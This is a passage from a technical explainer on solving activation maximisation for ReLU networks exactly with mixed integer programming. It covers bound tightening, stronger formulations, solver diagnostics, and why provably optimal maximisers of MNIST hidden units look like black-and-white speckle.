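The input set matters at least as much. Anderson and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs and allowed each pixel to move by at most 0.1 from a given image. On average, 27.8% of the ReLUs were stable. In a second network, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularisation), the share was 73.1%. Activation maximisation usually allows each pixel its whole range from 0 to 1, which widens every pre-activation range, so we should expect far fewer stable units.

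### Solving the two-input network

The two-input network is small enough to follow every step. The exact constants are −1.5 and 0.5 for the first hidden unit and −1 and 1 for the second. Putting these into the triangle formula gives

$$h_1 \le 0.25\,(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 \le 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

and therefore

$$g = 4h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \;\le\; 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2.0. This is the root bound, the upper bound before any branching. There, z₁ = 1 but z₂ = 0.5, and the relaxed second unit outputs 0.5 even though the two inputs are equal and the real unit outputs zero. Running (1, 1) through the actual network gives g = 1.5, so after one linear program, the maximum must lie between 1.5 and 2.0.

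Only z₂ is fractional, so the solver splits on it:

- With z₂ = 0, the second unit is off and h₂ = 0. The bound becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at most 1.5.
- With z₂ = 1, the second unit is on and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The bound becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5, which is also at most 1.5.

Neither half can beat the 1.5 already found at (1, 1), so (1, 1) is optimal. The solver proved this with three linear programs, without splitting on z₁. In the half with z₂ = 1, the linear program might well return the input (1, 0) with h₁ = 0.25, although the real network gives h₁ = 0 and g = 0.5 there. This mismatch doesn't affect the proof, because the solver needs only the bound from that half.

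Now replace all the constants with −10 and 10. The limits on the hidden units become

$$h_1 \le 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) + 5, \qquad h_2 \le 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) + 5$$

and the root bound rises from 2.0 to 25.5. Splitting on z₂ lowers it to 20.5 in both halves, which is still far above 1.5, so the solver has to split each half again on z₁. It solves seven linear programs instead of three and ends up checking all four activation patterns. (Splitting on z₁ first would not help.) A commercial solver would notice that 10 is too large in a problem this small and correct it. In a deep network it may not find a tight value on its own, and with 60 unstable units there are 2⁶⁰ patterns instead of four.

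### Solution times on digit classifiers

Fischetti and Jo maximised the activation of each hidden unit in their classifier, which had three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each. With bound tightening, the solver finished each problem within a second, often much faster. Without it, the solver was more than ten times slower. They don't list times for individual units. Zhu (2021) repeated their experiments in a bachelor's thesis, *Incorporating nonlinear distance metrics in mixed integer linear programming formulations*, and also needed less than a second for every unit in a network of this shape.

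For larger networks, the 2017 paper by Fischetti and Jo gives solution times only for a different task, constructing adversarial examples. The solver starts from a correctly classified digit and looks for the smallest total change in pixel values that makes the network score a chosen wrong digit at least 20% higher than any other digit. They ran 100 of these problems per network and model on a four-core notebook, with a limit of 300 seconds each. In the basic model, the solver, CPLEX, computes the constants itself by carrying the pixel limits forward through the network. The improved model uses constants from the layer-by-layer pass, which allowed up to five minutes for each bound.

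| Network | Hidden layers | Basic: solved | Basic: mean gap | Basic: mean time | Improved: solved | Improved: mean gap | Improved: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN1 | 8-8-8 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6 s |
| DNN2 | 8-8-8-8-8-8 | 97% | 0.2% | 48.2 s | 100% | 0.0% | 7.5 s |
| DNN3 | 20-10-8-8 | 64% | 11.6% | 158.5 s | 100% | 0.0% | 12.1 s |
| DNN4 | 20-10-8-8-8 | 24% | 38.1% | 263.0 s | 98% | 0.7% | 43.9 s |
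| DNN5 | 20-20-10-10-10 | 7% | 71.8% | 290.9 s | 67% | 11.4% | 171.1 s |

Runs that reached the limit count as 300 seconds, and the times leave out the tightening pass.

These times are for finding adversarial examples, not for activation maximisation. An adversarial example involves every hidden layer and the output layer, whereas a target in the last hidden layer of DNN5 depends on at most 60 binary variables, and a target in an earlier layer on fewer. The objectives also differ. On the 8-8-8 network, tightening the constants made finding adversarial examples less than twice as fast, but made activation maximisation more than ten times as fast. The table is good evidence that tight constants matter more as networks grow, but a poor guide to how many seconds a given unit will take.

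Zhu's thesis and a second one, Koot (2021), in *Retraining deep neural networks using mixed integer linear optimization*, trained networks of the same five shapes and repeated the adversarial runs. They also report what the tightening pass costs, both when the solver computes each bound exactly and when it stops after one second per bound. For DNN5, the results were:

| | Pass, exact bounds | Pass, 1 s per bound | Solved, basic model | Solved, exact bounds | Solved, 1 s bounds |
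|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 6,948 s | 70 s | 8% | 80% | 70% |
| Koot | 10,096 s | 154 s | 0% | 45% | 29% |

The one-second bounds provide most of the benefit. In Zhu's runs, exact bounds saved an average of 23 more seconds per adversarial example, or about 2,300 seconds over 100 examples, but took nearly 6,900 seconds longer to compute. The saving would be somewhat larger without the time limit. The two theses also report quite different results on networks of identical shape. Different computers may explain part of this, but so may different weights, since Anderson and colleagues note that difficulty can vary dramatically between networks with the same architecture.

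The exact pass's running time is a better guide to activation maximisation than the adversarial times, because the pass solves that problem for each unit. DNN5 has 70 hidden units, so the pass averages about 100 seconds per hidden unit for Zhu and 144 for Koot, including the time to find the minimum of each pre-activation. On the 8-8-8 network, Zhu's whole pass took 6.5 seconds, or about 0.3 seconds per hidden unit, which agrees with Fischetti and Jo's "within 1 second". Times vary widely between units, since those in the first layer need no search and those in the last layer need the most.

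The average time per unit was thus several hundred times longer with 70 hidden units than with 24. Fischetti and Jo mention computing times of an hour or more for two larger digit classifiers, with hidden layers of 30-20-10-10-10-8-8-8 and 50-50-50-20-8-8 units.

### Stronger formulations

Even with tight constants, the triangle relaxation still allows outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. Adding constraints that use the limits on the individual inputs, as well as the range of their weighted sum, can reduce this error.

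At the root of the two-input example, the relaxation had h₂ = 0.5 at (1, 1). But h₂ is either 0 or x₁ − x₂, and since x₁ is at most 1,

$$h_2 \le 1 - x_2$$

holds for every input in the square. At (1, 1) it forces h₂ to zero. Adding this one constraint changes the root bound to (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₂) − 0.5 = x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. The solver now has its proof after the root program, without branching.

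Anderson and colleagues derive all constraints of this kind. For a unit with inputs xᵢ, let ŭᵢ be the limit of xᵢ that makes wᵢxᵢ largest and ℓ̆ᵢ the limit that makes it smallest. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i \bigl(x_i - \breve{\ell}_i (1 - z)\bigr) + \Bigl(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i \breve{u}_i\Bigr) z$$

When I contains all the inputs, the constraint becomes h ≤ g − L(1 − z), and when I is empty, it becomes h ≤ Uz. The two big-M constraints therefore belong to a much larger family. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g, the whole family describes a single ReLU over a box of inputs as tightly as linear constraints can. Applying the family to each unit doesn't give the tightest description of a network of several ReLUs, although tighter units usually make the network's relaxation tighter too.

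A unit with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ such constraints, too many to write down. The solver therefore starts with the big-M constraints, solves the relaxation, and adds the constraint that the solution violates most. To find that constraint, it makes one comparison per input and includes input i in I if wᵢxᵢ is smaller than wᵢ(ℓ̆ᵢ(1 − z) + ŭᵢz). At the root of the example, only x₂ meets this condition, which gives the constraint h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Constraints added this way are called cutting planes, or cuts.

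Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on verification. For each of 100 digit images, Gurobi had to determine whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 could make a chosen wrong class score higher than the right one, with a limit of 30 minutes. On the network with standard training, the average time was 174 seconds with the new cuts and 1,233 seconds with the big-M model and Gurobi's own cuts. The big-M model failed to finish on 79 of the 100 images. On the network trained with L1 regularisation, the averages were 9 and 435 seconds. (These are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow runs.)

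It is uncertain how much of this carries over to activation maximisation. The cuts may help because the big-M model is especially weak near the boundary of the input box, and maximisers of a piecewise linear function tend to lie there, with many pixels at exactly 0 or 1. However, *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* omits the cuts because they bring little benefit in its networks, which have at most two layers of 16 ReLUs. The 8-8-8 classifier is about that small, and its MIP solves in under a second anyway. The cuts are worth trying on networks where bound tightening alone isn't enough.

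An extended formulation also achieves this tightness, by adding continuous variables to each ReLU instead of a large family of constraints. In Anderson and colleagues' tests, it was faster than the big-M model on the standard network, taking 890 seconds, but slower on the regularised one, taking 1,120 seconds to big-M's 435. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the available formulations as ranging from small ones with weak relaxations to strong ones that are too large to use.

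Partition-based models, also called P-split models, are a compromise between the big-M model and the extended formulation. They divide a unit's inputs into groups and give each group's partial weighted sum its own extra variables. A single group gives the big-M model, one group per input gives the extended formulation, and the user can choose a number in between. According to Plate and colleagues, the developers of these models found that they perform better in some applications. However, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still describes big-M as the most widely used formulation.

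### Rescaling and retraining

Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues choose the factors c for all units to minimize the total absolute size of the weights and biases, by solving a convex problem. In 360 networks, this rescaling reduced the average width of the ranges to 39% of the original, a larger reduction than they got from linear programs.

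But solution times fell only to 94%. Rescaling a unit by c multiplies its g, h, L and U by the same factor, so its triangle changes size but not shape. In exact arithmetic, the LP relaxation therefore gives the same bound on the target as before, though smaller numbers may still help the solver numerically.

Rescaling followed by linear programs reduced the times to 47%, compared with 57% for linear programs alone. But the 57% comes from all 1,080 networks, two thirds of which used a modified ReLU with a ceiling on its output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling. Plate and colleagues also warn that a few extreme cases may account for much of the combined speedup. Slightly fewer problems finished in time with both steps (299) than with neither (303).

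Changing how the network is trained has a much larger effect. With moderate L1 regularisation, Gurobi solved 352 of 360 problems within the limit, compared with 151 without it, and took about a ninth of the time on problems it solved both ways. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the problems about five times slower to solve. These results don't help someone who wants to understand an existing network, because retraining it may change which inputs its units respond to. But anyone training a small network specifically to study its units exactly should use some L1 regularisation and avoid dropout.

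Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) alter a trained network in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. They adjust the biases of units that are almost always on or almost always off until those units are stable, and merge units with very similar activation patterns. In a chemical engineering problem with three embedded networks, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. For activation maximisation, an input found this way is still a valid candidate once it has been run through the original network, but the upper bound applies only to the altered network.

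### Reading the log and checking the answer

A running solver prints a log line every few seconds. The most important columns are the incumbent (the highest activation found so far), the best bound (the current upper bound), and the gap between them, usually given as a percentage of the incumbent. For the two-input network, the log would start with an incumbent of 1.5, a bound of 2.0 and a gap of 33%, and end with the incumbent and bound both at 1.5 and a gap of zero.

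When the solver maximises, the incumbent can only rise and the bound can only fall. Some packages turn every problem into a minimisation, which flips the signs of both values. The percentage gap can be enormous when the incumbent is close to zero, even if the incumbent and the bound nearly agree, so it is better to record the two values themselves.

"Optimal" in a solver log usually means nearly optimal, because Gurobi and CPLEX stop by default once the gap falls below 0.01%. Users can also choose to stop earlier. Zhu accepted a gap of 1% and allowed an hour per adversarial example. With one-second bounds, all 100 runs on DNN5 reached that gap, in 262 seconds on average, while the basic model ran out of time on 68. A 1% gap means that no input can beat the incumbent's activation by more than 1%, which is enough for many purposes. The incumbent may still look very different from the true maximiser,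 since very different inputs can have almost the same activation.

By default, Gurobi and CPLEX let a binary variable differ from 0 or 1 by up to 0.00001, so an inactive unit can output up to 0.00001 × U instead of 0. This error is negligible if U is 10 but not if U is 100,000.

When one checks the solver's value by running the returned input through the original network, differences in the last few digits are normal, because networks usually store their weights with about seven significant digits and solvers calculate with about sixteen. If the difference is larger, the solution probably relies on the solver's numerical tolerance. A good repair is to note which units are active for that input in the original network, fix every z accordingly, and solve the remaining linear program. Pham and colleagues also run solutions through the original network, while the solver is still working, because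 their solver searches a pruned copy of the network and its values are only estimates.

As the example with U = 0.3 in the previous section showed, this check can't detect a constant that is too small. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the big-M encoding is exact if every bound is valid. Rounding alone can make a bound invalid, for example if a solver reports a maximum of 0.4999999 when the true value is 0.5, so it is sensible to widen every computed range slightly before using it. Running the training images and some random inputs through the network can then reveal any pre-activation that falls outside its range. An input that gives the target a higher pre-activation than the solver's final bound would also show that some range is too narrow.

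Another quick test is to run a short gradient ascent from the solver's answer, since the ascent cannot improve on a true maximiser. At (1, 0.8), the false optimum in the example with U = 0.3, the gradient with respect to x₂ is 4 − 1 = 3, so the ascent raises x₂ to 1 and reaches g = 1.5.

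## What the exact maximisers look like, and why they resemble noise

The images that Fischetti and Jo found for the hidden units of their digit classifier are provably optimal, so their lack of a recognisable pattern isn't due to a failed search. Much of the noisy look comes from the limits on pixel values and from how training affects the weights on pixels that are the same in every training image.

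### The experiment on handwritten digits

Fischetti and Jo trained their 8-8-8 network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The network has ten output units, one per digit. After 50 passes through the training images, it classified 93.04% of the test images correctly. This is modest compared with the 95.7% that Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) report in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. But it is far above the roughly 10% that guessing would give, so the hidden units must carry information about digits.

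Fischetti and Jo print some of the maximisers and comment that "no visual pattern can be identified" in them, a claim they limit to their own network. They don't say how they chose which units to print. They also give no activation values, so it is unclear how far a unit's maximum activation exceeds its strongest response to a real digit. They don't print gradient-ascent images for comparison, though where that search found no activation above zero, there was no meaningful image to print.

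### Three replications that disagree

In 2021 three students at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated the experiment in theses written under the same supervisor. The theses did not go through journal peer review. Each student trained new networks of the same shapes, so the weights and maximisers differ from the originals.

Koot expected that a hidden unit might represent part of a digit, such as a horizontal line in one area of the image, but visualised several units and found no pattern in any of them. Koot printed the image for one unit from the 8-8-8 network and one from the larger 20-10-8-8-8 network. Zhu maximised every unit of an 8-8-8 network with 93.19% test accuracy, printed one image from the first layer and one from the second, and saw no pattern in either.

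van Dijk (2021), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, disagreed. Two of van Dijk's images come from an 8-8-8 network and, by van Dijk's own account, resemble those of Fischetti and Jo. But one could argue, van Dijk wrote, that the first contains a slight curve and that the dark pixels in the second form a roughly circular shape. A third image, from the fourth layer of a 20-10-8-8-8 network, looked more scattered. Van Dijk took this as an illustration of overfitting, which is when a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones. That seems a weak inference from a single unit. The larger network was also the better one on new images, with 95% test accuracy compared with 93%.

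Van Dijk then maximised the output for the digit 1. The resulting image had no clear pattern and did not look like a "1". Some of the images that strongly activated one output also strongly activated others. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in a large photo classifier, where maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Van Dijk therefore maximised the output for 1 minus the sum of the other nine. The new image had much more of a pattern, but still no recognisable "1". However, lowering any of the other nine outputs increases this objective as much as raising the output for 1 does, so the pattern may have more to do with the other digits.

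Differences between the three students' networks may partly explain their different verdicts, but van Dijk considered the images similar to the published ones and still reached a different verdict. None of the four studies defined in advance what would count as a pattern, and each judged only a handful of printed images. People readily find curves and circles in random dots, so "slight curve" and "no pattern" may well describe the same picture.

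A useful control would be to mix the maximisers with those of an untrained network of the same shape, unlabelled, and ask viewers to pick out those from the trained network. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* makes a related comparison between trained and randomised units, though with a different type of network.

Simple counting would also do. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. If every pixel were black or white at random with equal probability, about 756 pairs would match, with a standard deviation of about 19. An image with 900 matching pairs has spatial structure even if nobody can name what it depicts. (When black and white are not equally common, one can shuffle the image's own pixels many times and compare with those counts.)

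### Why nearly every pixel is black or white

The allowed images that share a maximiser's pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a region with flat sides. Each pixel contributes two sides, at 0 and at 1, and each ReLU in a layer before the target unit contributes one, where its pre-activation is zero. Inside the region, the target unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the pixels, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, and possibly at other points too.

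In 784 dimensions, a corner is a point where 784 independent constraints hold with equality. If the layers before the target contain m units, at most m of these constraints can come from the units. At least 784 − m must come from the pixel bounds, and each of those pixels is exactly 0 or 1. A unit in the third layer of the 8-8-8 network has 16 units before it, so at least 768 of the 784 pixels in its maximiser are pure black or pure white.

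The minimum rises from 768 to 776 because all 16 of those units depend on the image only through the first layer's eight weighted sums, so at most eight of their constraints can be independent. A maximiser can't have more intermediate grey pixels than the first layer has units, however deep the target is. For the 20-10-8-8-8 network, the minimum is therefore 764.

An intermediate grey needs a hidden unit that sits exactly at its threshold. Suppose a network has one pixel x and computes

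$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x - 0.4), \qquad g = h_1 - 3h_2$$

g rises as x increases from 0 to 0.4, where the second hidden unit switches on and g starts to fall, so the maximiser is x = 0.4, a dark grey. With only eight first-layer units and 784 pixels, very few pixels can take intermediate values like this.

This proves only that at least one maximiser has this form. If several images tie for the maximum, a solver could return a greyer one. In practice it usually returns a corner, because the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner. None of the four studies reports how many pixels were grey, but the prediction is easy to check on any solved model.

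### Signs without sizes

This explains the hard contrast, but a crisp white "3" on a black background would have it too. The maximiser looks like noise because of which pixels are white.

For a unit in the first layer, as noted earlier, each pixel simply follows the sign of its weight. With w for the unit's 784 weights and b for its bias, the closed form is

$$x_j^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } w_j < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad g^* = b + \sum_j \max(0,\; w_j)$$

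and a pixel with a weight of exactly zero can take any value.

Deeper units follow nearly the same rule, with the effective weights v in place of w. Inside one linear region these are the coefficients of the pixels in the target's pre-activation. Since the image reaches a deeper unit only through the first layer, v is a mixture of the first layer's weights:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i W_i$$

Here Wᵢ lists the 784 weights of first-layer unit i. The number αᵢ is the total weight connecting that unit's output to the target through active units, and is zero if unit i is inactive. If no hidden unit is exactly at its threshold, the maximiser is white where v is positive and black where v is negative.

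When some hidden units do sit at their thresholds, the linear program can't follow v alone, because doing so would push those units across and change the pattern. The rule then applies to v plus some multiple of each such unit's own effective weights. But those are also mixtures of W₁ to W₈. So the solver's picture of any unit in this network, however deep, comes from adding the same eight weight images in some proportion and painting everything above zero white and everything below zero black. Only pixels where the sum is exactly zero can be grey. (In rare cases the whole sum is zero. Then a large family of images ties for the maximum, and the one that the solver returns is arbitrary.)

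The maximiser sets each pixel by the sign of its effective weight, regardless of the weight's size. If three pixels have effective weights of 2, 0.02 and −0.02, it sets them to 1, 1 and 0. The first two pixels look identical, although the second contributes only a hundredth as much as the first. The second and third look like opposites, although both have little effect on the activation.

Half of an image can change completely while the pre-activation barely falls. Suppose half of the 784 pixels have effective weights of 1 or −1, the other half have 0.01 or −0.01, and positive and negative weights are equally common in both halves. Without the constant term, the maximum pre-activation is 196 × 1 + 196 × 0.01 = 197.96. Swapping black and white in every pixel with a small weight lowers it by about 2%, to 194.04, as long as no hidden unit crosses its threshold.

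A unit could therefore have learned something orderly and still have a noisy maximiser. According to Erhan and colleagues, first-layer weights often resemble stroke detectors when a network is trained on digits. If such a unit has large weights along the stroke and tiny random ones elsewhere, its maximiser shows the stroke surrounded by black-and-white speckle of equal contrast, so a person could easily miss the stroke.

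The effective weights v are therefore worth displaying next to the maximiser, with small values in mid-grey. Computing them takes only one gradient calculation at the maximiser, although if a hidden unit is exactly at its threshold, the gradient depends on which side one chooses. None of the four studies includes such an image for its hidden units, so we do not know how much structure the sign rule hid in those networks.

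### Pixels that never change

Some of the signs may be purely random. During training, the gradient of the loss ℓ for the weight from pixel j to first-layer unit i is, for one training image,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i \, x_j$$

where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's pre-activation. If pixel j is 0 in every training image, this gradient is zero at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, which according to Zhu is how Fischetti and Jo trained their network, then never changes the weight. After 50 passes through the data it is still the random number that the programmer's software drew at the start.

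MNIST has many such pixels around the edges of its images, because the background has the value 0 and the digits sit near the centre. Zhao and colleagues call them "dead" pixels and note that far more pixels stay constant, or change in only a few images, in MNIST than in FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format.

Initial weights are usually independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the maximiser of a first-layer unit makes each dead pixel black or white with equal probability, independently of the others. These pixels look like noise regardless of what the unit has learned. Deeper units add up several first-layer weights per pixel, and the sign of that sum is also random. The signs are only approximately independent across pixels, because the maximiser's dead pixels also help determine which hidden units are active and hence the proportions α.

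These pixels can also add substantially to the activation. Suppose the initial weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/28, a common choice for 784 inputs. Making a dead pixel white if its weight is positive and black if it is negative adds 0.014 to a first-layer unit's pre-activation on average, so 100 of them add about 1.4. A solid white patch of the same 100 pixels would typically change the pre-activation by only about 0.36, in either direction, because it includes the negative weights as well as the positive ones.

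One might hope that weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, removes the problem by shrinking weights that serve no purpose. It does shrink them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that with step size η and regularisation strength λ, a weight that receives no gradient from the data is, after t steps,

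$$W^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t \, W^{(0)}$$

As long as ηλ is below 1, the factor in front is positive and the weight keeps its sign. With ηλ = 0.0001 and 93,750 steps (50 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 32), the weight shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size. For a first-layer unit, the maximiser still sets that pixel to full black or white, as it would without weight decay, although the pixel now has almost no effect on the activation.

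The result depends on the value of the background pixels. If a dead pixel has a constant value c instead of 0, the gradient for its weight is c times the gradient for the unit's bias at every step. Without weight decay, and with the same step size for weights and biases, all of a unit's weights on dead pixels therefore shift by c times the total change in the bias. If that shift is larger than the initial weights, they all end up with the same sign, and the maximiser of a first-layer unit has a plain border. So inverting the colours of the training images could change how noisy the maximisers look.

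A similar effect can cause speckle in the centre of the image, where the digits are and dead pixels can't be the explanation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Their weights then receive identical gradients, so the difference between the weights never changes. If one weight starts at 0.05 and the other at −0.05, and training adds 0.01 to both, they keep opposite signs. The maximiser then has one pixel white and the other black, even though the two match in every training image.

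Melamed and colleagues prove the general version. When all the training data lie in a linear subspace (a flat set of fewer dimensions than the input has), the part of each first-layer weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace stays at its initial value. They then show that this leftover randomness reaches the network's output. At any input in the subspace, the part of the effective weights that points out of the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

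$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,u}{2}}$$

where a is the share of hidden units that are active and u is the share of input dimensions that the data don't use.

Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the first layer's weights. But the gradient formula above applies to the first layer of a fully connected network of any depth, so under plain gradient descent the leftover part also stays unchanged in deeper networks. Some other training methods rescale the gradient separately for each weight. These methods still don't change the weights of dead pixels, but they can change the difference between the weights of pixels that merely vary together.

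Real digits satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues find that 86 directions contain 90% of MNIST's variance and 153 contain 95%. The other 631 directions share the remaining 5%, so training changes the weights along them slowly, if at all. Another of their experiments suggests that the initial weights left over after training also matter in deeper networks. They reduced MNIST images to 32 directions, trained three-layer networks on them, and varied the size of the first layer's initial weights. With smaller initial weights, an attacker needed larger changes outside those 32 directions to alter the network's answer, but changes of about the same size within them.

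That experiment concerns adversarial examples, so it only indirectly supports an explanation of noisy maximisers. Fischetti and Jo and the three students don't report the weights of their dead pixels, and none of them mentions weight decay. The gradient formula implies that these weights keep their initial signs. How much of the printed noise they account for is unknown, but a small experiment would settle it. One could train the 8-8-8 network twice, with the images in the same order, changing only the initial weights at the dead pixels. All the other weights would come out identical, so any difference between a first-layer unit's two maximisers would come from the dead pixels.

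### The readable patterns of 2009

Activation maximisation on digits doesn't always produce noise. Erhan and colleagues applied it to two kinds of network with three hidden layers. One was a deep belief network, which learns a probability distribution over its training images. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore corrupted inputs. They write that the third-layer patterns looked "interpretable and quite complex", and some of those for MNIST resembled digits. On 12 by 12 patches of natural images, they found stripes in the second layer of the belief network and corner detectors in the second and third layers of the autoencoder.

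For each unit, the nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern and maximum activation, although Erhan and colleagues didn't publish the activation values. They found this surprising for such a non-convex problem, and suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses have close to a single peak. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated its own unit. On larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the random starts no longer converged to one pattern. Reaching the same result from nine starts also doesn't prove that it is the global maximum.

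One reason for the difference in appearance is the limit on the input. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's length at the average for the training images, and let individual pixels take any value. Inside one linear region, and away from its boundaries, the best input of length ρ is

$$x^* = \rho \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

so each pixel is proportional to its effective weight. The three pixels with weights of 2, 0.02 and −0.02 would now have values in the ratio 100 : 1 : −1. On a scale where zero is mid-grey, the first stands out and the other two are practically invisible. (Sigmoid units have no linear regions, but the same reasoning holds approximately wherever the response is close to linear.)

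But the limit on the input is far from the only difference:

| | Erhan and colleagues | Fischetti and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | sigmoid | ReLU |
| Hidden layers | three, with 36 units shown from each | three of eight units |
| Training | without labels | to classify digits |
| Digit images | 2.5 million, with artificial distortions | the standard MNIST set |
| Allowed inputs | fixed length, any pixel values | every pixel from 0 to 1 |
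| Search | gradient ascent, best of nine starts | mixed integer program, proven optimal |

The training method could matter as much as the limit. Erhan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on images in which they had set randomly chosen pixels to 0 or 1. An edge pixel that is always 0 in the original digits is therefore sometimes 1 in the corrupted ones, so its weights receive a gradient. The autoencoder also uses the same weights to reconstruct the image, so errors at edge pixels change them too. Both effects should remove much of the initial randomness that plain classifier training leaves. The artificial distortions may also have moved some digits onto otherwise empty pixels.

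The closest thing to a direct comparison is a footnote by Erhan and colleagues, who report that keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 on MNIST, with the same kinds of network, "produced worse results". This suggests that the limit on the input accounts for at least part of the difference. But they published no images or numbers, and because they used gradient ascent, the worse results might also have come from a search that stopped too early.

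## Restricting the inputs to get readable maximisers

When every pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, the exact maximisers of hidden units in digit classifiers tend to look like speckle. Restricting the search to a smaller input set X can rule out such images. The search is still exact, but the maximiser is proved optimal only among the images in X, and it depends on X as well as on the unit.

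### A limit on total ink

On a black background, a white pixel uses one unit of ink and a grey pixel uses less. Limiting the total to B takes one linear constraint and no new variables:

$$\sum_j x_j \le B$$

Pixel values can't be negative here, so this sum is also the image's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

Under this limit, the pixels with the largest positive effective weights get ink first, as long as no hidden unit is at its threshold. In the earlier example with effective weights of 2, 0.02 and −0.02, a limit of 1 turns only the first pixel white. Dead pixels stay black unless their leftover random weights are among the largest.

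The limit also means that the picture shows where ink raises the activation but not where it lowers it, because pixels with large negative weights and pixels that hardly matter are both black. If the digits were black on white, the same limit would have the opposite effect.

An ink limit usually makes the problem easier to solve. With a limit of B, the highest pre-activation of a first-layer unit is its bias plus the sum of its B largest positive weights, rather than all of its positive weights. For 784 random weights with a standard deviation of 1/28, a limit of 10 lowers the sum of those weights from about 11 to about 0.9. This makes the big-M constants smaller, and more units are likely to be stable.

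In the two-input network, g = 4h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, where h₁ is active when the inputs add up to more than 1.5 and h₂ when x₁ is larger than x₂. Limiting x₁ + x₂ to B gives:

| Limit B | Maximiser | g at the maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (B, 0) | B − 0.5 |
| 1 to 5/3 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 5/3 to 2 | (1, B − 1) | 3B − 4.5 |

The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2/3) tie when the limit is 5/3. A limit of 1.6 gives (1, 0), which may suggest that the unit detects a large x₁ with a small x₂, while a limit of 1.8 gives (1, 0.8), which may suggest that it detects two large inputs. Each answer is proven optimal for its limit, and the unit does respond to both patterns. Which pattern appears depends on the limit, so it is worth solving for several limits. When the limit is below 0.5, no allowed input activates the unit.

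### Sparse inputs for digit classes

In *P-Split Formulations*, Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022) used an ink limit on MNIST classifiers and named the task "optimal sparse input features". For each digit, they looked for the image with at most 5 or 10 units of ink that maximises that digit's output. Their networks had two hidden layers of 50 or 75 ReLUs. They trained five networks of each size, which gave 50 problems for each combination of network size and ink limit. They chose such low limits mainly to keep the problems solvable in reasonable time.

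The big-M model took an average of 21 seconds on the smaller networks at a limit of 5 and 25 seconds at a limit of 10. On the larger networks, it took 113 and 176 seconds. These averages exclude problems that at least one of the compared formulations failed to finish within 30 minutes. P-split models, which divide each unit's inputs into groups, took 84 and 124 seconds on the larger networks with four groups, but 929 and 1,109 seconds with 50.

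These times are short for networks with 100 or 150 ReLUs, given that the 70-unit DNN5 took about 100 seconds or more per hidden unit. The ink limit may explain part of the difference, but DNN5 also has five hidden layers, while these networks have two.

Zhao and colleagues limit the number of non-zero pixels instead. Each pixel gets a binary variable y, which must be 1 if the pixel is anything other than black:

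$$x_j \le y_j, \qquad \sum_j y_j \le N, \qquad y_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

This adds 784 binary variables. If these y variables could take fractional values, the solver could set each y equal to its x, and the constraints would reduce to an ink limit of N. The ink-limited maximum is therefore an upper bound on the pixel-limited one. It makes sense to solve the ink-limited problem first, because if its maximiser has at most N non-zero pixels, that maximiser also solves the pixel-limited problem.

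The two pictures should often be similar. An ink limit adds one constraint that can hold with equality at a corner, so in the 8-8-8 network at least one maximiser has at most nine intermediate grey pixels. If the limit is a whole number N, that maximiser has at most N + 8 non-zero pixels.

Zhao and colleagues print pictures for the digits 0 and 1 with 10 and 20 pixels, and remark that the larger limit makes for better recognition. Because a few small areas can take up most of the pixels, they add a spreading constraint. They divide the image into k × k equal blocks, and each block must contain its share of the N pixels, rounded down or up:

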